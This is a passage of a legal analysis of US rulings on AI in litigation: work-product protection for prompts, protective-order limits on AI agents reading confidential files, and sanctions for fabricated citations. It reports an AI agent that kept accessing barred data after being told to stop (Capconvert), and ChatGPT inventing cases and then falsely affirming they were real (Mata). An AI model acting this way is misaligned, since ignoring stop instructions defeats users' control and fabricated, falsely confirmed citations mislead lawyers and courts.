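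The result doesn't depend on that last remark, though lawyers have quoted it widely. Even if OpenAI's staff had read every word Warner typed, they would not have been her adversaries. The remark also doesn't fully answer Rakoff, who was concerned with the company that keeps the text as well as the program that replies to it. Patti seems to have been more troubled by the consequences of the defendants' theory, which they supported with a single Law360 article and no case law. He agreed with Warner that the theory would "nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment".

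Patti applied the same protection to the other side. After reading two of the defendants' internal investigation reports privately, he let them withhold both.

*Warner* is a weak precedent because its reasoning about AI is an alternative ground for denying a late motion. Bodman's *Client Use of Generative AI During Litigation May Make Privileged Info Discoverable* (2026) cautions that the decision gives no blanket protection. Patti noted that the defendants had no evidence that Warner had uploaded their confidential documents to an AI platform.

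### Morgan v. V2X

Archie Morgan apparently had done so. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), in the federal district court in Colorado, Morgan, a former manager, was suing V2X for discrimination and retaliation, also without a lawyer. The case had a protective order, which limits how parties may use and share confidential material exchanged in a lawsuit. V2X wanted the order to cover AI expressly and wanted Morgan to name the AI tool he was using. Morgan accepted the idea of an AI clause but argued that his choice of tool was work product.

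Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell ruled on March 30, 2026, that the doctrine covered his use of AI. Like Rakoff's critics, she relied on the text of Rule 26(b)(3), which its drafters extended to a party's own preparations in 1970 because some courts had been protecting only what attorneys prepared. She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case, to which this civil rule did not apply, and because Heppner had acted apart from his lawyer, whereas a pro se litigant is both party and advocate.

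Braswell also disagreed with Rakoff about privacy. She accepted that the popular chatbots collect what users type, but noted that companies such as Google do too, and their customers still expect some confidentiality. She thought chatbot users arguably had a stronger claim to privacy than email users, because designers build chatbots to invite candid disclosure. She also thought the text was highly unlikely to reach V2X unless some legal process forced its disclosure.

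Braswell read the rule as giving extra protection only to the opinions of attorneys and other representatives. A party's own impressions, including those of a litigant without a lawyer, get only ordinary protection, which an opponent can overcome by showing substantial need.

Morgan still had to name the tool. A party claiming work product has to show that disclosure would reveal protected thinking, and Morgan had only asserted that his choice of software would reveal strategy. Braswell could not see how a product's name would reveal it. V2X had a good reason to ask, since it could not judge whether its information was at risk without knowing who held it. Braswell gave Morgan ten days to name every AI platform he had used on confidential material, but did not order him to produce his prompts.

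She then wrote her own clause for the protective order. Neither side may put confidential material into an AI tool unless the provider's contract meets these conditions:

- The provider may not store or use what it receives to train or improve its model.
- It may pass the material to another company only where the service cannot run otherwise, and that company must accept duties at least as strict as the court's order.
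- The user must be able to have all the confidential material deleted on request.

A party relying on such a contract must keep written proof of its terms. The first condition is best read as allowing some storage, since a total ban would leave the right to deletion with little purpose.

Braswell rejected Morgan's draft, which required a "secure, closed-circuit environment", because that seemed to address outsiders breaking in rather than what the provider might do with the text. V2X's draft appeared to follow the terms of its own contracts with AI vendors. Braswell acknowledged that her version would rule out most free and cheap tools and so disadvantage pro se litigants, and she warned both sides against marking too much material confidential. Morgan could still use any tool for work that didn't involve V2X's confidential information.

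The second condition may be the hardest to meet with an agent. A chatbot user deals with one provider, while an agent may send passages from a confidential file to a research database, a translation service and a document store during one task. A lawyer would need acceptable terms from each company that receives those passages.

### Prompts that lawyers write

The closest ruling on a lawyer's own use of AI, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, predates both *Warner* and *Morgan*. In that case, authors accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT on their copyrighted works without permission. Their lawyers had tested ChatGPT before suing and used some of the results in the complaint. OpenAI demanded the rest, including tests that did not support the authors' claims.

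In June 2024 a magistrate judge in California ordered the lawyers to produce all of it, along with their account details and records of how they had run the tests. He considered the account settings and failed tests closer to facts than to opinions. On that view, the lawyers had waived protection for the whole subject by using part of it in the complaint.

District Judge Araceli Martinez-Olguin overturned the order that August. According to eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024), she held that the prompts contained "counsel's mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT". They were therefore opinion work product, which waiver can force a party to produce only if the lawyer's thinking is itself at issue and the need is compelling. She treated the account settings and failed tests as opinion work product too, according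 to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025). The plaintiffs did lose protection for the prompts behind the results in their complaint, as McGuireWoods (2024) notes.

In *Tremblay*, the lawyers typed their prompts into a product run by their opponent, OpenAI, which presumably had copies on its servers and may have wanted the account details partly to find them. Under a strict reading of the adversary test, typing the prompts might itself have waived protection, but the argument over waiver was about the complaint. The issue will seldom arise, because few litigants are suing the maker of their AI tool.

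In a later case in the same federal district, Anthropic also asked for every prompt and output the plaintiffs had not relied on. Mondaq reports that the court refused because the demand went too far, whether the material was fact or opinion. That reasoning is more useful to a lawyer who uses an AI agent, because she doesn't have to prove that each intermediate search expressed an opinion.

### Texas, New York and the later federal rulings

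Warner and Morgan had no lawyers, and lawyers wrote the *Tremblay* prompts. *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, the Texas case of June 2026, is closer to *Heppner*, because the executive who consulted ChatGPT had a lawyer but wasn't one himself. Judge Grant Dorfman still protected the executive's chats and, as Spencer Fane notes, found that *Heppner* didn't apply. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes the ruling as a minute entry, a brief note on the court's docket that gives other judges little reasoning to rely on.

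According to ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* (2026), Dorfman kept the executive's thinking private on the condition that the executive identify every document from the other side that he had entered into ChatGPT, including material under the protective order. Whether the executive had breached that order was still undecided. Braswell also kept the litigant's thinking private and made him account for other people's documents.

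The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reports that in the same month Justice Rhonda Fischer, a New York state trial judge, quashed a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit. Braswell's reasoning on waiver had left open the possibility of legal process. If other courts follow Fischer, an opponent in a civil case can't avoid the work-product rule by subpoenaing the same text.

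Disputes about companies' use of AI have produced more mixed results. In the film studios' copyright suit against the image generator Midjourney, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. to hand over some information about their own use of AI. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that the judge found Midjourney's broader requests irrelevant or blocked by work-product protection.

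Expert witnesses are the clearest exception so far. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert, the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes, had a research assistant use OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out which of a large body of documents she should read. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose the prompts, apparently the first federal decision of its kind, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026).

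District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld that order in November. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains that he also relied on the federal rules requiring an expert's report to disclose the basis for her opinions. Oliver held that prompts that determine which documents she reads are part of that basis. The group must comply by December 18, 2026, although it had told Shell that it stored no experimental prompts.

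### How far the decisions conflict

Commentators disagree about whether the courts are split. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan et al., 2026) describes the Texas and New York rulings as a break with *Heppner*. An article in the National Law Review attributes Rakoff's ruling to two facts, the consumer privacy terms and the lack of a lawyer's direction, and argues that changing either would change the analysis.

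There is no conflict yet on attorney-client privilege. Warner and Morgan had no lawyer to communicate with, and Dorfman protected the Texas chats only as work product. The Texas Lawbook warns that Dorfman's ruling does not revive privilege for conversations with a chatbot. Clients should assume that privilege won't keep such conversations secret.

The facts explain most of the difference between the work-product rulings, but not all of it. A pro se litigant does the job of a lawyer, so Rakoff could accept *Warner* and *Morgan* without changing his mind about Heppner. The judges disagree about people who have lawyers but prepare on their own initiative. Rakoff would probably read the doctrine just as narrowly in an ordinary lawsuit, since *Shih v. Petal Card*, the decision he declined to follow, was a civil case, although Braswell suggested that his view applies only in criminal cases. Dorfman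 took the broader view under Texas rules, which do not bind a federal judge in New York. A company executive's private session with a chatbot could therefore be protected from disclosure in one court but not in another, unless a lawyer had asked for it.

### An agent's plans, searches and logs

An agent leaves a much longer record than a chatbot. The partner defending Brandt Pumps typed one instruction telling her agent to draft a motion, but the software may have stored the plan the model produced, every search it ran, every file it opened and the time of each step. The buyer's lawyers might demand all of it.

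The partner's instruction is the easiest item to protect because she wrote it for the lawsuit and it shows what she wants to argue, much like the prompts in *Tremblay*. The same is true of any corrections she typed.

The agent's plan is harder to classify. It qualifies at least as ordinary work product, because the rule covers material prepared *for* a party or its lawyer, regardless of who or what prepared it. The stronger protection covers the opinions of an attorney "or other representative". The rule's list of representatives includes an "agent", but in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. Patti's description of AI as a tool helped Warner on waiver, but it doesn't help the partner here, because a tool has no opinions for the law to protect. Her better argument is that the plan reveals *her* thinking, which is more persuasive if she edited or approved it than if she never opened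 it. Even if that argument fails, the buyer would struggle to show a substantial need for the plan, because it can study the same evidence itself.

Searches usually reveal more than plans do. The buyer could learn what Brandt's lawyer fears from a query such as "seal failure known before shipment". In 1985, in *Sporck v. Peil*, the Third Circuit protected a lawyer's selection of a few documents out of the thousands produced in a case, because the selection showed what the lawyer thought mattered. Braswell cited *Sporck* without deciding how far it extends. It should cover searches that follow from the partner's theory of the case, though a judge might hesitate to protect hundreds of queries that the model devised and no lawyer read. If the agent ran the same searches to choose reading for Brandt's expert witness, the Connecticut ruling favors disclosing them.

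The log of times, file names, recipients and vendors has the weakest claim to protection. Many firms would keep it for security or billing whether or not anyone had sued, and the doctrine doesn't protect ordinary business records. The partner also bears the burden of proof. Braswell relied in part on a Kansas decision that required a party to show that its calendars and event logs contained mental impressions, and an entry recording only that the agent sent an email at 4:10 p.m. contains none.

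Some log entries deserve protection, such as a list of the Brandt files the agent opened while looking for weaknesses in the defense. A judge could let the partner black out those entries and still make her reveal which of the buyer's confidential documents the agent sent to which company. *Morgan* and *Tate* both support that kind of order.

The partner may also want to use the log herself. If the agent emails a privileged memo to the buyer by mistake, her best evidence of reasonable precautions could be a log entry showing that she had told it to withhold anything she wrote. Under the approach in *Tremblay*, relying on that entry would waive protection for it, and a judge could order her to produce other factual entries about the same mistake.

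## Airbnb v. Tillman, where giving an AI agent a folder counted as submitting its contents

In *Morgan v. V2X*, Judge Braswell protected a litigant's own use of AI but restricted what he could do with his opponent's confidential documents. A federal court in Kansas has since applied a similar restriction to the use of an AI agent. Alan Tillman is representing himself as the defendant in a trademark suit, *Airbnb, Inc. v. Tillman* (No. 2:25-cv-02702). On December 2, 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that he had submitted Airbnb's confidential files to an AI tool by letting an agent open them on his own hard drive.

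### The clause and how the parties changed it

Some federal courts publish a form protective order that parties can adapt to their case. The Kansas court revised its form at the end of 2025 to add an optional paragraph on AI, which appears in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders*. The paragraph applies when a party submits the other side's confidential information to any AI tool, and it extends to that party's vendors and experts. The party must "ensure" that:

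- it can delete all the confidential information from the tool when the case ends;
- nobody outside the protective order can see the information or the tool's results;
- it uses the tool in a secure environment.

Airbnb and Tillman adopted the paragraph with two changes, and the court entered their order on March 6, 2026. Under their version, a party that "intends to submit" confidential material to an AI tool had to "first certify in writing" each safeguard to the side that produced the material (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*).

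The agreed wording made a breach much easier to prove, because Airbnb only had to show that Tillman had used the tool without sending the certificate. Under the court's form, Airbnb would have had to argue about whether the tool was secure, and Tillman might have had a decent answer.

### "Nothing has been uploaded"

Airbnb then produced confidential marketing data, campaign reports, settlement agreements and an expert's report. In an email on April 22, it reminded Tillman of the procedures he had to follow "before uploading" its documents to an AI tool, and he replied that he would comply.

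At his deposition on July 29, Tillman testified that he had written nearly all his papers for the lawsuit with ChatGPT's help. The protective order used the word "submit", but he insisted that it covered only uploading and that "nothing has been uploaded", because Airbnb's files were on his own drive. When pressed about the expert report, he acknowledged that he had used AI to examine it.

Two weeks later he described his setup by email. He kept every file Airbnb had designated confidential in a "local case repository" on his D: drive. A project in the desktop version of Codex, an AI agent that OpenAI built mainly for programmers, had permission to open that folder "when performing litigation tasks". He later added that the project ran on a ChatGPT account at the Business level or higher.

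At a conference on September 8, Wieland said she could not "under any read of the English language" believe that giving Codex access to all of Airbnb's confidential documents did not count as submitting them. In October, the court temporarily barred both sides from giving an AI platform access to each other's confidential information.

Tillman also asked the court to rewrite the clause so that an AI program's "intentional selection, retrieval, indexing, or review" of a document would count as submission even if the file stayed local. The request implied that the existing clause didn't cover local files. Wieland called the change unnecessary and noted that Tillman's proposed definition would have covered what he did.

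### Where the text of a local file goes

Codex runs on the user's computer, but the language model it relies on usually does not. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, explains that when the model requests a command that prints a file, Codex runs the command on the user's machine, adds the printed text to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The file's text leaves the machine when Codex sends the conversation. As Bolin described it in January 2026, Codex resends the whole conversation with each request, so if it had opened an expert report, it would have sent the text again at every later step until it condensed the conversation to save space.

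The destination depends on how the user has set up the software. *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an address at chatgpt.com for users who log in with a ChatGPT account. At least part of the expert report therefore very probably reached OpenAI's servers. Tillman was right that the file stayed on his drive, but almost any upload sends a copy and leaves the original in place.

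The default settings may encourage the same mistake. OpenAI explains that the commands Codex runs have no network access unless the user approves it. This stops a command from sending a file to an outside website, but Codex still sends the command's output to the model.

Tillman's defense is stronger for files the agent never opened. A command that lists a folder sends only the file names, and a keyword search may send only the matching lines, so the text of some Airbnb documents may never have left his computer. Wieland's remark in September would cover those documents too, because it was about access to all the documents. Tillman's admission that AI had examined the expert report is a narrower basis for the ruling.

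The broad reading fits better with a duty to certify *first*, because an agent chooses files as it works and the user can't know in advance which ones it will open. But that reading could also cover people who never meant to use AI on the documents, such as a litigant whose laptop came with an assistant that can search the whole drive.

### If the model runs on the user's own machine

Codex users can choose a different model server, and Vaughan's list includes an address on the user's own computer. A litigant with a powerful enough computer can download a model and run the same loop without sending any file text to a provider. Whether a protective order allows this depends on its wording.

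The Kansas clause covers information submitted to an "AI tool", whoever runs it, so Tillman would have needed to certify the safeguards even before using a local model. But he could have done so truthfully. Running a model does not change its weights, so Airbnb's text would have existed only in files and session records on his own disk, which he could erase.

Other courts' clauses would lead to different results. Bush's *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language* (2026) includes an order from *Fiorito* under which parties may not "upload or otherwise disclose" protected material to AI platforms. That order would seem to allow a local model, which discloses nothing. Kilpatrick's *Protective Orders in the Age of Generative AI* quotes orders from two criminal cases in Washington State that forbid loading material into an AI tool if someone who has not agreed to the protective order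 retains rights to the data. Those orders would also seem to allow a local model.

The *Morgan* clause fits local models badly. As quoted by Kirkland & Ellis (2026), it bans putting confidential material into any AI platform unless a contract prevents the provider from training on it or passing it on. A company that publishes a free model usually has no such contract with the people who download it, so a literal reading would forbid local models, even though they are the safest option. A judge would probably reject that reading, but a careful litigant would ask the court before using one.

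These answers all assume that the agent's other tools also run locally. If it searches the web or an online research database, its queries could still disclose confidential details to outside companies.

### What the judge ordered and what she refused

Wieland granted each side's motion in part. She permanently barred Tillman from opening or reviewing Airbnb's confidential material with any AI program. She also ordered him to store the files where his AI tools cannot access them and to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion.

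She refused to ban AI from the whole case, so Tillman can still use ChatGPT to draft from public records and his own documents. She also declined to strike the filings he had prepared with AI. Since he had used ChatGPT for nearly everything he wrote, striking them could have left him with almost no defense on file.

A California case from July 2026 shows why moving files is safer than telling an agent to ignore them. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) describes *Capconvert v. Brown*, in which a court had barred a former employee, Benjamin Brown, from using AI agents developed, trained or prompted with his old employer's information. Brown said he had told his agent to "Stop working" and to disable its scheduled jobs, but it continued to access the data. A magistrate judge found that he had violated the order and said his distinction between his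 own actions and the agent's "rings hollow". The order expressly named AI agents, so Brown had less room than Tillman to argue about its wording.

Tillman's deadlines run from December 9 to December 31, 2026. Either side can also file objections with the district judge within 14 days of being served with the ruling, under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 72(a). The judge must change any part that is clearly erroneous or contrary to law. Either side could still object when Robinson wrote on December 5.

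### Certifying what a provider will delete

Tillman told Airbnb that he could erase his case folder and the outputs saved on his computer when the case ended, but that he could not "independently certify" what happened to copies in the provider's own storage and backups. This was a better point than his argument about uploading, because the clause required him to certify that he "can delete all Confidential Information from the AI tool", and a customer cannot inspect OpenAI's servers. His inability to certify deletion did not excuse him, since a party who can't give a required certificate can keep the documents away from the tool or ask the court to change the clause first.

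Months earlier, in the same court, the defendants in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, a suit over emissions from a chemical plant, asked to keep even nonconfidential discovery material out of public AI tools. According to Boehning and Toal, writing for the law firm Paul Weiss, the defendants argued that such tools retain and learn from what users enter, which can make privileged material "practically impossible to claw back". The judge granted the restriction in March 2026. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* (2026) describes this approach as more expansive than the one in *Morgan*. The concern about retention also applies to Tillman's account, but the concern about learning applies less because OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default.

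A court order can prevent a provider from deleting data it intended to delete. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order arose from the New York Times' copyright claims against the company, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them indefinitely, including those of users with no connection to the lawsuit.

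*How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) lists ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team among the accounts the order affected, along with ordinary use of the API, the service through which other software calls OpenAI's models. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI never stores the prompts or answers.

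The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs on September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to several dozen listed web domains, most of them apparently news sites.

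Airbnb produced its documents in 2026, so the order did not affect them. But Business is OpenAI's newer name for the Team plan, and a similar order today could cover an account like Tillman's. A litigant with a Team account whose case ended in June 2025 could have certified in good faith that she could delete her opponent's files, then deleted them on the last day of the case, and OpenAI would still have kept the text. OpenAI's deletion policy already made an exception for data it is legally required to retain.

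Other people may also see retained chats. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the Times access to 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company complied after a process meant to remove or mask personal and other private information. Software that looks for names and phone numbers could easily miss the confidential terms of a settlement.

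A zero-data-retention agreement comes closest to solving the problem, because the provider has nothing to delete. Bolin says Codex supports such agreements. Courts could also ask for a promise that users can keep, in which a party certifies what its provider has agreed to in writing, including any exception for legal orders, and agrees to tell the other side if it learns that such an order has blocked deletion.

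### Setting up the Brandt folders

Suppose the judge in the Brandt Pumps case enters the clause that Airbnb and Tillman agreed on. The buyer, who is claiming lost profits, produces customer contracts and sales records marked confidential.

The clause restricts only what Brandt receives from the buyer. It doesn't cover her own maintenance records or the partner's settlement memo, so she can let her agent open them if privilege and her duty of confidentiality allow. She must not give the agent access to the buyer's records until she has sent the certificate. Files from unrelated clients should never be in the agent's workspace.

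She will need to enforce those limits in software, because the agent may not follow an instruction. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes settings that let a Codex user mark each folder as readable, writable or denied, and let a firm's administrators restrict which settings employees can choose. Without a "deny" rule, putting the buyer's records in a separate folder may not stop Codex from reading them. Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access* reports that Codex can read files elsewhere on a computer but write only in its workspace.

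Folder rules also leave gaps because they cover the commands Codex runs on the computer but not outside connectors, which Bolin notes must enforce their own limits. The partner's agent can also reach the firm's document store and her mailbox. If the buyer's lawyers emailed her the sales records, the agent could find them there even though she had blocked the folder on her disk.

Brandt is the party making the certification, and the partner who would presumably sign for it knows few of the facts firsthand. The firm's IT staff can tell her who has access to the workspace and how they have secured it, but only the vendor can explain its backups and how it handles court orders. She should get both answers in writing before she signs. If Brandt's damages expert wants to run the sales records through an AI tool of his own, she will need the same information about that tool.

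Suppose a second grower sues Brandt, and the partner uses the same agent for both cases. The Kansas form allows a party to use confidential information only in the lawsuit that produced it, unless the parties agree to include related cases. If the agent uses the first buyer's sales figures to estimate the second grower's losses, Brandt breaches the order even if nobody outside the firm sees the draft. The partner might not notice the breach, because the draft could contain a plausible number with no source.

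Deletion is also harder if the agent keeps one memory or search index for both lawsuits. The form treats extracts and summaries containing confidential information as copies, which the receiving party must return or destroy when the case ends. The partner may be unable to remove the first buyer's information without damaging her work on the second case. She would do better to give each case its own workspace and conversation history. The agent can still read a shared folder of Brandt's own engineering documents in both workspaces, which preserves much of the convenience of a single agent.

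### Privilege and lawyers' duties

*Tillman* is a magistrate judge's reading of one agreed order, and no other court has to follow it. The case concerned Airbnb's confidential material, and a dispute over privilege would raise further questions.

An opponent could cite the ruling against a client who connects an agent to a folder of legal advice. It supports the claim that the client has handed over the folder's contents, even without choosing particular documents. The opponent would still have to show that this destroyed confidentiality. Parties routinely give documents to outside companies without losing confidentiality, and the Kansas form lists litigation-service providers among those who may receive confidential information. The provider's terms would also matter, as they did in *Heppner*.

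The ruling has even less bearing on work-product protection, which a litigant usually loses only by exposing the material to an opponent. In *Morgan*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado treated work product and the limits in the protective order as separate questions. A party can therefore breach a protective order by giving an agent the other side's documents and still keep its own prompts private.

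Tillman is not a lawyer, so the rules of professional conduct did not apply to him. But protective orders also bind lawyers, and the Kansas form covers counsel of record and their firms. A lawyer who gave an agent the same access without certifying would break the same clause. If she did so knowingly, she could also face discipline under Model Rule 3.4(c), which forbids knowingly disobeying an obligation under a court's rules. Confusion about the technology would be unlikely to excuse her, since the judge in *Capconvert* rejected that excuse even from Brown, who had called himself "merely a lay person".

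## Mata v. Avianca and its successors on sanctions for fabricated citations

Judges have dealt far more with AI output that lawyers file in court than with protective orders that limit what lawyers may put into an AI tool. The usual problem is a fabricated citation, a reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. The best-known sanctions for fabricated citations came in June 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*, where a lawyer had relied on a chatbot. In several later cases, many people handled the draft before filing, and each assumed that someone else had checked it. A lawyer who signs an AI agent's draft can easily make the same assumption.

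### What the lawyers did in Mata

Roberto Mata sued Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. The airline argued that he had missed the two-year deadline in the treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to the federal court in Manhattan, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed what Schwartz wrote. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, found that Schwartz had asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy paused the deadline, and that ChatGPT had made them up. LoDuca read the draft for style, read none of the cited cases, and filed it on March 1, 2023, under penalty of perjury.

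Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew the filing. In April Castel ordered them to produce copies. LoDuca got more time by falsely saying he was on vacation. He then swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had prepared, which attached excerpts ChatGPT had written. One of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", begins as a wrongful-death claim and turns into a different passenger's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz had searched for the full decision without finding it, but did not disclose this. He did not admit using ChatGPT until May 25, when he said it had only supplemented his research, although it had supplied all of his substantive arguments.

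Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about getting help from a reliable AI tool, but the lawyers had failed to check the cases and had then stood by them. He added that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted what they had done in March or April.

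Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, and it replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. A model's answer about its own output is not independent confirmation. An agent that looks up each citation in a case-law database provides a better check because the result comes from outside the model, but the lawyer still has to check whether the agent ran the search and what it returned.

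LoDuca's role is the closer parallel for someone supervising an agent. He never used ChatGPT and didn't know that Schwartz had. Castel reasoned that a careless inquiry might only be unreasonable, but that signing after no inquiry was bad faith, especially as LoDuca knew that Schwartz had little experience of federal law. The partner defending Brandt Pumps would be in a similar position if she approved her agent's motion after reading only a filing summary that listed the parties and the fee.

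### Lacey v. State Farm, where an outline passed between two firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), an insurance dispute, the US District Court for the Central District of California appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to decide part of the case on its behalf. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates, whose lawyers built the brief around it. They didn't know that AI had produced the research, and they didn't ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

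Wilner could not find two of the authorities and emailed the lawyers. Later that day K&L Gates sent a revised brief without those two, and an associate thanked him for catching errors that had been "inadvertently included", but about half a dozen AI errors remained. Wilner learned that AI was involved only after he ordered a sworn explanation. He thought the resubmission was perhaps the worst part, because by then the lawyers had a specific warning that their research was unsound.

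The special master struck the plaintiff's briefs and denied the discovery she wanted, although she had done nothing wrong. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, most of which covered his own fees for sorting out the problem. He did not sanction the individual lawyers, calling the episode a "collective debacle" and accepting their apologies as sincere.

Wilner was harsher about AI than Castel. He wrote that no reasonably competent attorney should outsource research and writing to it, particularly without trying to verify the results. Read literally, that would rule out using much of what legal AI vendors now sell, and rule-makers have mostly preferred Castel's position. Wilner had reason for alarm, because the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and he came close to putting its invented cases into a judicial order.

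### Firms whose lawyers ignored the AI policy

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's civil rights suit, the large Southern firm Butler Snow defended Jefferson Dunn, Alabama's former prisons commissioner. The firm filed two discovery motions containing five citations that ChatGPT had invented. According to Legal AI Governance, a partner, Matthew Reeves, had used ChatGPT for research without verifying the results. The firm's written June 2023 policy required approval for such use and independent verification. Retired Florida judge Ralph Artigliere (2025) notes in *When AI Policies Fail* that the firm also had an AI committee.

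In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco disqualified Reeves from the case, along with two other partners who had put their names to the motions, William Cranford and William Lunsford. She referred all three to the state bar. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that she also ordered them to send her decision to their clients, opposing counsel and the judges in all their pending cases. She found that two other lawyers who had signed were not responsible for the errors. One of them appeared in the signature block of a faulty motion, according to the order from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama (2025), so a name on the filing was not enough for a penalty.

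Manasco spared the firm because it had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct". Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) quotes her as saying that, for the partners, the firm's repeated warnings showed the need for "more than a fine and reprimand".

A Delaware judge divided the blame in the same way in 2026. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in the state's Court of Chancery. Richard Rollo, of the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger, used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to help draft and condense a brief. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was running a pilot of the tool, which the firm had not approved for general use. A 2025 policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy. Rollo gave the citation check to a junior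 lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without looking at the authorities himself.

Rollo's brief cited real cases but attributed some fabricated quotations and legal propositions to them. When the defendants complained, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions. Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. Under the court's version of Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless circumstances are exceptional. She held that the firm's policy and its training of more than 200 employees were exceptional circumstances. Castel had found nothing exceptional about the firm in *Mata*, which arranged its AI training after the event.

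A firm can therefore protect itself by writing a policy and training people in it, at least where the lapse looks isolated. This gives firms a good reason to adopt policies but less reason to check whether anyone follows them, since Butler Snow and Richards Layton both escaped sanctions although their rules had failed. The problem affects different kinds of firms. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who keeps a public database of these cases, records that Sullivan & Cromwell apologized for fabricated and misquoted citations in a motion of April 9, 2026, after opposing counsel pointed them out.

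### The powers judges use

A federal judge who discovers a fabricated citation can sanction the lawyer under several powers, and the choice of power affects what the judge must find about the lawyer's state of mind.

| Power | State of mind required | Use in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on an opponent's motion | None beyond objective unreasonableness, once the lawyer has had 21 days to withdraw the filing | Rarely needed, because judges usually act first |
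| Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | In the Second Circuit, subjective bad faith | *Mata* |
| Inherent power over the court's own proceedings | Bad faith; in the Ninth Circuit, also recklessness combined with something like an improper purpose | *Lacey*, *Johnson* |
| 28 U.S.C. § 1927 | Unreasonable and vexatious multiplication of the proceedings | Castel declined to use it in *Mata* |
| Referral to the bar | None for the referral itself; discipline depends on the conduct rule | *Johnson* |

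Rule 11's duty to inquire applies whatever the lawyer believed. But when a judge raises a possible violation unprompted, the lawyer has no 21-day period in which to withdraw the filing, so the Second Circuit, whose decisions bound Judge Castel, requires bad faith. Castel found it partly through conscious avoidance, which means knowing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately not confirming it. Schwartz met that description once he had searched for "Varghese" and failed to find it.

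In *United States v. Cohen*, decided in the same court in 2024, the judge by contrast imposed no sanction. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, had found three fake cases with Google's chatbot and passed them to his own attorney, who cited them. A second attorney told the court that she could not verify them, and the judge found no bad faith. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, read the case as showing that failure to verify does not automatically lead to a penalty.

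Rule 11 does not apply to discovery motions, as Ropes & Gray notes in its summary of *Johnson*, so Judge Manasco relied on the court's inherent power. Her ruling matters for AI agents because discovery is one of the first tasks firms give them.

A referral sends the matter to a disciplinary body that applies its own standards, and even an honest mistake can breach the duty of competence under them. Discipline tends to be heaviest where a lawyer lies about the error. Colorado suspended Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day in 2023, with all but 90 days stayed, after he discovered fake citations before a hearing, said nothing, and blamed an intern. Brinsa reports that the US Justice Department's misconduct office found that a federal prosecutor had knowingly violated his duty of candor after he told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake and did not mention AI.

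### How large the penalties are

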